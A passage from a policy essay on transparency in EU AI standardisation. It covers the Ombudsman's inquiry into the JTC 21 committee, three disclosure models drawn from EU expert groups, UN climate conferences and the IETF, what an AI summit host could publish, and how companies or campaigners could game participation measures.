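CEN and CENELEC could also publish the number of participants by type of employer without naming anyone. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that the JTC 21 plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 had around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, plus observers from Japan and Canada. Counts by type of employer seem no more likely to breach confidentiality than these figures.

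### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 12 May 2025, four months after publishing its study of JTC 21, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission answered on 28 August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing who employed the experts. The campaign group could have asked for a review of that answer but, according to the Commission, did not.

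It had already complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants declare their interests and clients, and improve the balance of interests on the committee.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened her inquiry on 26 September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and noted that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. She also asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their employers.

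The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It argued that the Court of Justice's 2024 judgment on public access to harmonised standards does not extend to minutes, agendas or experts' contributions. It added that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that the EU's rules on access to documents therefore oblige it to refuse.

Anjinho read the judgment differently. In a letter of 30 April, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had not taken a position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Her reading seems better, because the judgment's one reason for disclosure covers only finished standards, and that does not rule out another reason for releasing a list of employers. She asked for a meeting before 16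 June to discuss, among other things, whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

The European Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November 2026. According to her office's case summary, she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of finished standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's part in the process. She still encouraged the Commission to use "the means at its disposal" to persuade the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and she suggested ways to do so, which the summary does not list. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

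The decision does not open the committee's papers to the public. The Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. She could therefore make suggestions only to the Commission, which does not have to follow them.

The Commission's request for AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have helped smaller companies and civil society take part. The Commission amended that request in 2025 and could amend it again to require them to report how many experts come from each type of employer. It also helps fund the standards bodies and could attach a similar condition to the grants.

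A change in the law would be more durable. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes the Commission's October 2026 proposal to replace the existing regulation. The European Parliament and national governments can amend the proposal, so they could add a duty to publish affiliations if it lacks one.

### Three existing models of disclosure

The EU, the UN and the IETF already disclose participation in quite different ways. The table applies each model to AI standards or summits.

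| Model | What it would reveal | What would stay hidden | Cost in privacy and candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of the Commission's expert groups | Members, agendas, minutes and submissions | Most consultants' clients | Some people's names and interests; minutes may become bland |
| UN climate conference list | Name, nominator and declared employer of everyone with a badge | Who spoke, and who saw a draft | Names of thousands of people, some of whom may face risks at home |
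| IETF archive | Who proposed each text, and most of the argument about it | Private conversations and undeclared funding | A permanent public record of what each person wrote |

Corporate Europe Observatory proposed the European Commission's expert groups, which advise it on laws and policies, as a model for JTC 21. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission applies the rules governing expert groups* counts around 660 groups and 460 sub-groups. Their papers are published by default. The register of expert groups names people who sit in a personal capacity or represent an interest shared by several organisations, unless they give good reasons for anonymity. It names the representatives of individual organisations and governments only if they consent. A similar register for JTC 21 could list Microsoft without naming its engineers.

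The Commission objected that the conflict-of-interest rule would exclude AI companies. But the same system has places for industry representatives, and the declarations of interests that the register publishes come from people appointed in a personal capacity. JTC 21's experts don't fit neatly into either group, because they formally speak for themselves but an employer usually pays them. CEN and CENELEC could avoid the problem by copying the publication rules without the ban.

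The register works imperfectly even for the Commission's own groups. The decision, which the previous Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, signed in February 2025, found no deadlines for publishing documents and no requirement to list the ones that officials withhold. Users have to know the group's name and the meeting date to find a paper. One business advisory group's minutes describe the discussion only in general terms, without members' individual positions, so a dataset built from them would have an empty "texts proposed" field. Still, the Commission adopted the current rules in 2016 in the context of an earlier Ombudsman inquiry, which is some reason to think that pressure from the Ombudsman can work. But the Commission does not run JTC 21, so the same pressure may not work there.

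The UN's list would suit AI summits better than committees, because the question at a summit is often who attended. It would identify company staff on government delegations only if they declared their employer. A host could therefore require attendees to name their employer before they get a badge, with an exception for people who explain why disclosure would endanger them.

An archive like the IETF's would let researchers answer the most questions, but it also has the biggest drawback, which is that participants may speak less openly. A company engineer might privately concede that her employer's proposal has a flaw, but she may be less willing to do so if her manager, a competitor and a journalist can all search for the concession. If the real discussion moved to private calls, a public archive could end up containing less than JTC 21's closed minutes do now.

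JTC 21's experts also joined on the understanding that their colleagues would not quote them, so a new rule should apply only to future meetings. Publishing the comments after a standard is finished, under the organisation's name rather than the individual's, would keep much of the archive's value with much smaller drawbacks. The comments would appear too late to help anyone oppose the text, but the dataset does not need them in real time.

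### What a summit host could publish at once

An AI summit host can act without a standards body's permission or a change to UN rules. *Why COP31 must break free from fossil fuel influence* (Suba, 2026) says the hosts of a climate conference could, on their own, publish full lists of the presidency's team, disclose all funding and partnerships, adopt conflict-of-interest rules, and release summaries of their meetings with outside parties. Suba wrote it for Transparency International, which campaigns for such rules, but the disclosures are useful whatever one thinks of the companies involved.

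An AI host could adopt all of these and add lists specific to its own event:

- the organisations admitted to each session, including dinners and company workshops;
- the organisations that saw a draft of the declaration, with the date;
- the employers of seconded staff and the names of contractors;
- the number of people in each session whose employer is unknown.

None of these requires the names of ordinary delegates. Britain set a precedent by publishing its Bletchley guest list by organisation. Past hosts could do some of this now if they have kept their registration records. France and India, for example, could each release the number of people in each session by sector.

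The summaries of outside meetings should cover the months before the host announces the summit's theme. Delaying their publication by several months would protect ongoing negotiations without making the summaries less useful to historians of the summit.

### How people could game the measures

Any published measure gives people a reason to change what it counts. In the invented committee, the software companies could withdraw C and D, who never made a proposal. The companies' share of the headcount would fall from 40% to 25% with no loss of activity. They could also register people under a trade association's name or pay a consultant to attend.

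The count of accepted changes is just as easy to inflate. If A split each of its four accepted changes into three, the companies would have 13 accepted changes instead of five and would overtake the university. A company that wanted to look inactive could ask an academic whose laboratory it funds to submit its proposal. If the measure counted chairs but not editors, companies could exchange a chair's post for an editor's, which may offer more control over the wording.

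People who want a committee to look balanced have the opposite incentive. Adding five charities that never attend would cut the companies' share of the headcount from 40% to 27%, and a standards body under criticism might find that easier than paying for one union expert's time. Campaigners can also raise the companies' share by classifying every consultant whose affiliation is unclear as industry.

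Publishing several measures together makes this harder, since withdrawing C and D would not change the companies' active heads or accepted changes. Merging split proposals during coding addresses some of the remaining problems. Random checks would help with declarations. O'Reilly suggested that the Commission review a random sample of its reasons for withholding expert group documents. A secretariat could check a sample of affiliations in the same way and take away voting or speaking rights from people who give false answers.

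Client declarations would still be the easiest part to evade, because usually only the consultant and the client know about the payment. An auditor could ask to see the contracts of a few randomly chosen consultants. Many consultants have promised their clients confidentiality, so the committee would have to make the audit a condition of joining, which might keep away some of the people it needs.
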